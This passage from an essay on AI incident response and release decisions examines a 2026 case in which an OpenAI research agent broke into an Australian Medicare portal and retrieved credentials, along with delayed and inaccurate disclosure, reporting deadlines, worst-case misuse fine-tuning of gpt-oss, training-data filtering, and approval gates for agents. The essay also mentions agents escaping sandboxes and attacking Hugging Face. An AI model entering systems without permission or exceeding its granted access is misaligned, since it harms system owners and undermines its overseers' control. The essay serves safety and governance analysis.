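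In this example, a response that reached 40% of the copies would do better than the original response even if it came as late as day 100. The developer can still respond early, as long as it keeps looking for copies afterward. If it sends a first warning on day 12 that reaches 30% of the copies, then reaches 40% on day 30, the total is 22,560, almost as good as reaching 40% at the start.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It assumes every copy is equally harmful, although the people hardest to reach may be doing the most damage. It also assumes a steady rate of harm and omits harm from the response itself, such as when criminals learn from a warning what the AI can do.

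It also assumes that reach doesn't depend on speed, but delay often reduces reach because people download more copies, companies delete logs and customers change their addresses. If each day of delay reduced the developer's reach by one percentage point, responding on day 11 would reach 31% and save 384 units instead of 30. Most of the value of acting early would come from reaching people before they became harder to find.

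### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 is a good test of notification because only one organisation could fix the vulnerability, and OpenAI knew which one. In the model, a single warning could have achieved full reach, so each day of delay counted in full.

OpenAI was running an experimental model inside the company, without all the safeguards of its public products. According to the company's statement, much of which is reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one task was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble finding the figures. It discovered a way into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, ran commands there, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI has found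 no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages about the breach that ministers later released. The agent entered the portal on 18 June, US time. OpenAI did not notice until after the Hugging Face attack, when it searched billions of old training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

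| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agent enters the portal, 18 June | OpenAI has documented the breach, 12 August | At most 55 days |
| Notification | 12 August | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Reading the e-mail | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Almost 36 hours |
| Confirming the flaw | 11 September | 15 September | 4 days |

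The detection and notification delays total 84 days, the figure that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) calculates from the prime minister's dates. Counted in a single time zone, the total is 83 days, because it was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in.

Detection took longer than notification and needs a different remedy, because a developer can't tell victims about an incident it hasn't detected. OpenAI now blocks live internet access in these research environments and believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff to the activity, according to Smalley and Greig (2026) in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. This is OpenAI's own judgement about an incident it has already studied, which is weaker evidence than detecting a new incident would be.

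The 29 days are harder to excuse. By 12 August OpenAI knew which website its model had entered. If Services Australia had been told that day, it could have started looking for the flaw, saving its logs and replacing credentials. Its staff began assessing the e-mail as soon as they read it, on a Friday afternoon, and were working on repairs by Monday. They seem to have needed a warning much more than a finished investigation.

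They were also unlikely to find the breach themselves. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach might never have been discovered without the e-mail. Other people could also have used the hole, and OpenAI's records could show what its own model had done through it but not whether anyone else had found it.

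### How the warning travelled

OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, describes the warning as five paragraphs signed off "Best". Staff checked the inbox once a day. Albanese, the prime minister, objected to OpenAI using a generic inbox as its only channel and said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

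The government caused some of the later delay. Information Age found in the documents that the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the e-mail arrived. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia first asked the company for details on 22 September. A developer should therefore tell the national cybersecurity agency when it sends the e-mail, and follow the e-mail with a phone call to check that someone has understood it.

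OpenAI identified all four cases in mid-August but did not tell the agencies until September, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). It told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency, on 24 September.

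OpenAI told the institute last because it thought the case too minor to meet its standard for disclosure. Agents had tried and failed to get around the institute's access controls, and the data they downloaded seemed to be public. Ranking cases this way makes sense for assessing harm, but it is a poor way to decide where to look for evidence. According to Information Age, the agent that broke into the Medicare portal had just tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute, so the institute's logs might have contained evidence of the first part of the same incident. OpenAI could have asked the institute to keep those logs with almost no effort.

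### Why OpenAI waited

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the organisations concerned. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the breach and for how it handled its response. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI had aimed to give the government a full account, and now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings and then kept the agencies informed. Kwon said it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

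Waiting does not guarantee an accurate notice, even when the reason for waiting is that an early one may be wrong and send people looking for the wrong thing. The notice OpenAI sent after four weeks was wrong. In it, the company said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in a statement published later that month, it said the model had retrieved credentials.

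This error was serious because replacing credentials is one of the few protective steps a victim can take immediately. An agency that trusted the e-mail might have left the old credentials in place. OpenAI would have done better to write in August that it had not yet checked whether the model had taken credentials and that Services Australia should replace them anyway. That notice would have been less complete than the one it sent but safer to rely on.

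One case can't show that early notices are always better. If OpenAI had written to Services Australia about a breach that hadn't happened, the agency's security staff would have worked through the night for nothing. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and after a careless first search it could have sent false alarms to many more. Before sending a notice, a developer should at least confirm that its agent contacted the system and did something there without permission. OpenAI seems to have known both by 12 August.

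### What a legal deadline would change

The EU already sets deadlines for companies to tell regulators about incidents involving general-purpose models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. According to Fortune (2026), companies have 15 days to report serious incidents and two days to report the most severe. The EU's voluntary code of practice for such models sets intermediate deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It also expects companies to report what they know at first, then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

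California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. But the law defines critical safety incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would probably not cover an agent that read a government's files without hurting anyone. In September 2026 Fortune reported that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents such as its agents' takeover of a German wiki.

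These laws might not have applied to the Medicare breach, but their deadlines give a useful comparison:

| Deadline after discovery | Latest date, counting from 12 August | Days earlier than OpenAI's e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 14 August | 27 |
| 5 days | 17 August | 24 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 |

None of them would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI discovered the breach. The EU and California deadlines are for reports to an authority. A company could meet them without the organisation with the vulnerable server being told, unless the authority told it or another law required the company to.

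Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a company has met a deadline. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but would not tell journalists when it received the report.

Australia is now planning its own rules. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyberattacks by agents. That recommendation is only to consider mandatory reporting, whereas The Express Tribune's headline is *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), though the government may well go further than the recommendation. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator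 after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes the planned regulator, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also wants significant penalties. Legislation is due in 2027.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. If the reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, and the penalties for missing it are heavy, a company can avoid the deadline by not searching its old records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched. A reporting rule would work better alongside a duty to monitor agents and keep the records.

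The government released the review's recommendations but not its findings, so outsiders can't check what the review concluded about delays inside the government. A rule for AI companies won't fix those delays.

### Disclosure can't be undone

Disclosure is irreversible, which is a better reason to wait than the wish for a complete account. In Gray's terms, it is a real action, like paying out cash. Sending a correction compensates for a mistaken notice without undoing it, because some recipients will have acted on the first version and others will never read the second.

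A correct notice can also do permanent damage. If it describes how an agent got into a server, other attackers can use the method on any similar server that its owner hasn't yet repaired. OpenAI took account of this risk by reporting the flaw in Artifactory to JFrog, the company that could fix it.

Security researchers commonly tell the software's maker about a flaw first and publish the details once a repair is available. This works less well for a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, because no repair will reach all the copies. A developer who waits until it is safe to publish might wait forever. The developer instead has to ask what each group of people could do with the information. A company whose software the model can attack needs to know which weakness to repair. People who might get a call in a relative's cloned voice need to know that such calls are possible, but not which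 settings produce the best imitation.

A developer usually has options between silence and publication. It can tell the affected organisation on the day it confirms the basic facts, tell regulators soon afterwards, and withhold technical details from the public until the vulnerability is fixed. Brown and Patterson's e-mail server similarly sent a provisional notice at once and a final notice hours later.

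The first message can be short. It should include:

- what the agent or model did, with dates and addresses that the recipient can look for in its own logs
- what the developer has not yet checked
- what the recipient should do now, including which records to keep
- whom to telephone, and when the next update will come

The second item needs the most care because "We found no evidence" can mean that investigators searched thoroughly and found nothing, or that they have barely looked. Recipients will probably find it reassuring either way. OpenAI's sentence about credentials would have been much less misleading if the company had explained which records it had searched.

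Telling people in private also has drawbacks. Smalley and Greig report that Anthropic announced in July that its agents had compromised the systems of at least three organisations, which it has not publicly named. This may protect the victims from embarrassment and further attacks, but it leaves their customers dependent on them for any warning. If those customers need to change a password or watch a bank account, keeping the names private for long is hard to justify.

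In the Medicare case, the public had less to gain from an immediate announcement. OpenAI found no sign that its model had seen individual records, so patients could have done little in response. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. It would have been reasonable for Services Australia to keep the breach secret for a few days while it closed the security hole, but the agency could have done that in August.

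### When the cause can't wait

Finding the cause comes late in the order because investigators can usually still determine it later. When a delay would prevent that, they should look for the cause earlier.

Sometimes the team can't stop the harm without knowing part of the cause. Newson's group at Google had to find the bad change before it could undo it, and Knight's staff spread the fault by guessing wrong. Both teams needed to know which component was at fault, but they didn't need a full explanation. A team that can switch everything off may not need to identify the component first.

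Finding the cause also becomes urgent when many copies may share the fault. Suppose a developer knows only that one fine-tuned model gave a customer dangerous advice. The fault might come from the original model, from the customer's training data or from compression. If it is in the original model, thousands of other users may need a warning, but if it is in the customer's data, only that company does. The developer therefore has to investigate the cause first, at least far enough to tell who is affected. It can start by running the same prompts on the original model.

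The most obvious reason to hurry is a planned restart. Before OpenAI scheduled its tests to resume on 7 July, explaining why the agents were cooperating could have waited a few days without much harm. Once the date was set, OpenAI needed the explanation by then, because the restart would recreate the conditions of the original incident. OpenAI could also have postponed the restart, which would have been easier than meeting the deadline. Postponing is usually possible, since the people who want to know the cause and the people who want to restart generally work for the same company.

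Before a restart, responders should establish how the agents got in, what they were trying to achieve, and whether the same conditions would give them a reason to try again. If responders can't tell, they can still change the conditions, for example by removing the impossible tasks or giving each agent its own server.

An early explanation can also be too narrow. OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem and later blamed the models' behaviour. Investigators who blamed the flaw in Artifactory would check other servers with that flaw and miss the Medicare breach, which involved a different weakness, a different server and a task about skin medicines. Investigators who blamed the models' behaviour would look through every run in which an agent had struggled to finish its work.

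That wider search is expensive. Information Age reports that, in the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was using around 7,000 dedicated processors to review about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Few organisations could afford a search on that scale. A smaller organisation would have to begin with a crude filter, such as selecting every run in which an agent used a password nobody had given it. It could start before it fully understood the cause, then widen the search as the explanation improved. Each match would begin another investigation, with evidence that may soon be deleted and an owner who may not know that anything has happened.

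## Which investigations have to come before release or action?

A team that can roll back a bad release can learn from it afterwards, because the rollback limits the damage. If nobody can undo the release, a postmortem helps only with later ones. The same questions are more useful before release, while the answers can still change the decision. Database designers handled the output commit problem in the same way, by having the bank's computer save whatever it needs for recovery before it instructs the cash machine to dispense money.

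### What waiting is worth

Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open option value. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to develop a natural area. Someone who waits a year can still build on a valley, but can't restore it after building. Arrow and Fisher showed that if better information may arrive, waiting is worth more than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests, even to someone who doesn't mind risk.

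A developer can delay publishing a model's weights but cannot take them back once they are out. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint project of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) go through a framework for AI models in general and mark the steps that rely on the developer's continued control, such as rolling back a release. They conclude that developers of open-weight models should set lower warning thresholds because they can do so little after publication.

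Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 and that the model has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. The developer can investigate first, which causes a loss of 3 from delay but reveals any flaw, and then release the model only if it is sound. Releasing a flawed model causes a loss of 20 if the developer can recall it and 150 if it can't.

release now = 10 − 0.1 × cost of the flaw

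investigate first = 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6

Investigating first is worth 6 whether or not the developer can recall the model, because a flawed model is never released. If the model can be recalled, releasing now is worth 8, so the developer should release it, much as web companies do. If it can't, releasing now is worth −5, and investigating first is better whenever a flaw would cause a loss of more than 40.

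The weak point is the assumption that the investigation reveals the flaw. It may reveal nothing.

| Choice | A flaw costs 20 | A flaw costs 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 8 | −5 |
| Investigate first and always find the flaw | 6 | 6 |
| Investigate first and find it half the time | 5.5 | −1 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 5 | −8 |

In the right-hand column, the plan is better than never releasing the model only if the investigation finds the flaw at least 57% of the time. A developer should therefore decide before the delay starts what it will test and which results would stop the release, because the delay is wasted if no result would stop it.

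### Testing the model an attacker would make

OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more safety testing. Developers had usually tested open-weight models by checking whether they refused harmful requests, but developers can learn little from this about what happens once somebody removes the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead tested gpt-oss by training it for misuse.

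They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who still couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then did what such an attacker might do:

1. They rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. It kept its general abilities.
2. For biology, they trained it to answer specialist questions while browsing the web, and to find errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols.
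3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.
4. They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

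The maliciously trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but not by much. The cybersecurity training made little difference, and no model completed the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the maliciously trained model did not reach the High level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI published the weights that August.

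Training gpt-oss to be malicious was a much better test than counting refusals, and few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same training, so they underestimated the worst those models could do. That error makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is safer than making it look less dangerous. But the researchers also had little training data and used simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

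In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured the model against a shifting standard, using its own framework and without external oversight. The outside non-profit SecureBio helped run further biology tests, but OpenAI alone decided what the results meant.

The more serious problem is that the baseline moves with each release. If each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of acceptable releases can add up to an unacceptable risk, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that on one of the biology tests, the best models were already within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A new model could improve on them by almost nothing and still be dangerous. Developers therefore need a fixed limit as well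 as a comparison with earlier models, and OpenAI's High level at least provides such a limit.

According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. When Casper and colleagues published their survey in March 2026, they knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported such tests.

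Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of its model Inkling in July 2026, after four outside organisations had tested it and the company had run its own fine-tuning study of worst-case abilities (Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026)). Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes versions with refusals suppressed, which corresponds to the first step of OpenAI's procedure. The company concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, so it too relied on a baseline that changes as other models are released.

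Thinking Machines Lab kept the weights of its next model private at first. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), dated 5 November, offers the model through the company's own service and promises the weights for the following week, once outside testing is complete. Hosting the model first lets the company withdraw it, but announcing a date for the weights before testing has finished makes withdrawal harder, because customers will already be expecting them.

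Smaller developers may not be able to afford OpenAI's procedure, but they can do part of it. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides tools for comparing a model with a version whose safeguards have been removed.

### Safeguards that survive publication

A developer can use a worst-case test to decide whether to publish a model, but the test doesn't make the model safer. Most safeguards added late in training are easy to remove, so researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

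The most thorough public attempt is *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filters flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, such as "pathogen". The stricter filter discarded every match, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The other filter used a small model to review the matches in the final stage of training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

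The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't weaken this resistance either, which is important because honest users routinely fine-tune models.

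However, each of these attacks took only about 17 hours on two processors, while OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had a million dollars. *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that filtering stops a casual attacker, but much weaker evidence that it stops a well-funded one. The models were also small, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned if somebody supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A second defence, circuit breaking, prevented this by disrupting the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied text. An agent that can search the web may find such text itself.

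OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on more of that data. Casper and colleagues infer that the details of the filtering matter. They think filtering works best for whole fields of science and poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether it can work for hacking, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

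Other researchers try to protect the finished weights. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes locking a small, safety-critical part of the model, for example by encrypting it, while leaving the rest open to fine-tuning. Its tests exclude attackers who bypass or replace the locked part, on the grounds that this takes far more resources. That is reasonable for casual misuse, but determined attackers are the most likely to commit them. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences of this general kind weaken as an attacker continues training.

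UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares the available measures. Its staff describe their ratings as best guesses.

| Measure | The institute's assessment |
|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Among the most important, because it reduces the risk of a release |
| Audits with full access to the weights | Among the most important, because they measure that risk accurately |
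| Training the model to resist tampering | Attackers can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of examples |
| Filters supplied alongside the model | Trivial to disable, but useful against accidents and unskilled misuse |
| Releasing in stages | Lets the developer watch how people use the model before publishing the weights |
| Withdrawing the model | Slows its spread but can't roll it back |

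The institute helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, so its high opinion of filtering is not independent confirmation. Still, both of its leading measures have to come before publication, and filtering has to come before training. Developers therefore need to identify dangerous knowledge before they train the model, when it is easiest to leave out.

### Asking before an agent acts

A developer can spend weeks deciding whether to publish a model. A company that uses an AI agent faces a similar choice whenever the agent is about to take an irreversible action, but usually has only seconds to decide. The most common safeguard is to make the agent wait for a person's approval.

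Somebody first has to decide which actions need approval. Zhai and colleagues' categories and POLAR's scores offer ways to do this, but some mistakes in describing the agent's tools are much worse than others. A person reads an unnecessary request if the software treats a reversible action as irreversible, but if it makes the opposite mistake, nobody gets a request and the company may lose its data.

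Suppose asking a person costs $1 of their time and a wrong deletion costs $50,000 (both figures are invented). If the person always catches a wrong deletion, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of one is above 1 in 50,000. By that reasoning, an agent should ask about nearly everything.

People stop reading requests when they have to approve too many. Suppose an agent takes 50,000 actions a year, 500 of them irreversible, and makes ten serious mistakes, all among those 500. A reviewer who sees only the irreversible actions might study each request and stop nine of the mistakes. If the same reviewer had to approve all 50,000 actions, they might read one request in ten and stop only one mistake.

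Those numbers are also invented, but studies of browser warnings suggest that the problem is real. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of security certificate warnings, which were often false alarms, but only about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. So people do pay attention to some warnings, and a company can try to keep its approval requests from being ignored.

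The best way to limit how many actions need approval first is to make fewer of them irreversible. Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, so an agent can request one without anyone having to decide on the spot. The company can then require approval only for actions that it can't delay or reverse.

Even a careful reviewer can approve a harmful action if the request describes it inaccurately. If the PocketOS agent had asked for approval, its request might have repeated its wrong guess that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and Crane might well have agreed. The request should therefore come from the system that will carry out the action. A message from Railway that named the production database and listed its backups would have been much harder to approve by mistake.

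A second AI model could also check the agent's record before an irreversible step. Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of the failed runs they examined, the record contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They thought an independent checker could have caught many of the errors, but they didn't test one. A checker would be most useful for picking out the few requests that a person should read carefully.

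### What to learn before the next permanent failure

If its next failure would also be permanent, an organisation needs to study near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but didn't) instead of learning mainly from failures. OpenAI had two near misses before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026: the message board that staff noticed in May and the port sweep on 27 June.

The most useful thing to find out about a near miss is why the harm didn't happen. The flawed report to the Victorian Children's Court changed no decision because a lawyer happened to read it on the day of another hearing. That was closer to luck than to a safeguard, and the department would have been wrong to count on it again. If nobody investigates why the harm didn't happen, near misses can make people less careful. Staff who have seen agents escape their sandbox several times without consequences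 may start to see escapes as normal.

When a disaster has no near misses to study, organisations can write a "pre-mortem", in which they imagine that it has happened and work backwards to its causes. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* traces an imagined attack back to mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments, and ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. A company could do the same for its next release.

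The postmortem should also name the person who may authorise a restart, as OpenAI has now promised to do. That person shouldn't be responsible for keeping the stopped work on schedule. The system should stay off until they have stated in writing whether the conditions that caused the incident are still present.

Companies should rehearse notification as well as rollbacks. A developer could send a practice warning to a national cybersecurity agency or a hosting company and measure how long the warning takes to reach someone who can act. The developer can't rehearse with every possible victim, but it can find out in advance whether its usual contacts are inboxes that somebody checks only once a day.

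### Should the review be blameless?

Google's *Postmortem Culture* recommends blameless reviews, which look for the causes of an incident without accusing individuals and assume that people acted in good faith on what they knew. The main reason is that engineers who fear punishment will hide their mistakes, and the organisation will repeat them. Candour matters even more after permanent harm, because investigators often can't reproduce what happened and have to rely on people's memories.

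A blameless review assumes that everyone acted in good faith, but sometimes the investigation has to determine whether they did, as with the officials behind Robodebt. People who can't get back what they lost also have a strong claim to know who made the decision and whether anybody had warned the decision-makers, which hardly anyone needs to know after a four-minute outage.

Aviation has a workable compromise. US regulators generally don't penalise pilots for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. This gives pilots a reason to report near misses. Crimes and accidents don't qualify, so investigators can still hold people responsible for those.

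AI companies could protect staff who promptly report their own mistakes, while holding executives responsible for decisions to release a model, restart a test or ignore a warning. The published account can leave out employees' names and still include their reasoning, which Mowshowitz complained was missing from OpenAI's report. For example, it can refer to "the engineer on call" and include that engineer's reasons for letting the test continue.

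### Delay can be permanent as well

Delaying a model also harms people who needed it sooner, and releasing it later can't undo that harm. A security team might have used the model to find a vulnerability before an attacker did, or a doctor might have used it to reach a better diagnosis.

This is a good objection to ignoring the loss from delay, but the calculation above already includes that loss. If the loss from waiting were 6 instead of 3, waiting would be better only when the loss from a flaw would be more than 70, instead of 40. An urgently needed model with small possible flaws should be released sooner. Even a large loss from delay doesn't justify publishing a model whose flaws could be catastrophic.

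Researchers have removed safeguards from closed models through the fine-tuning services that companies sell, so those services need testing too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues from this that restricting weights misses the real weakness. But a company can close a fine-tuning service on the day it discovers the problem, which it cannot do with weights it has already released.

A developer can make waiting less harmful by offering the model in a form it can still withdraw. Thinking Machines Lab suggests giving defenders early access, then opening a monitored service to the public, and publishing the weights only when the evidence supports it. If hosting the model reduced the harm caused by waiting from 3 to 1, investigating first would be better for any flaw that would cause harm greater than 20, before counting harm done by the hosted version. The company says the stages have to move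 quickly, or defenders will be preparing for a model that is already out of date. It has not yet said what evidence should stop a release from moving to the next stage.

Agents sometimes have even less time. If an agent at a bank sees a thief emptying an account at 3 a.m., the customer could lose all their money if the agent waits until morning for approval. The bank can authorise the agent in advance to freeze the account, since staff can reverse a freeze in a minute, and still require a person's approval to close it.
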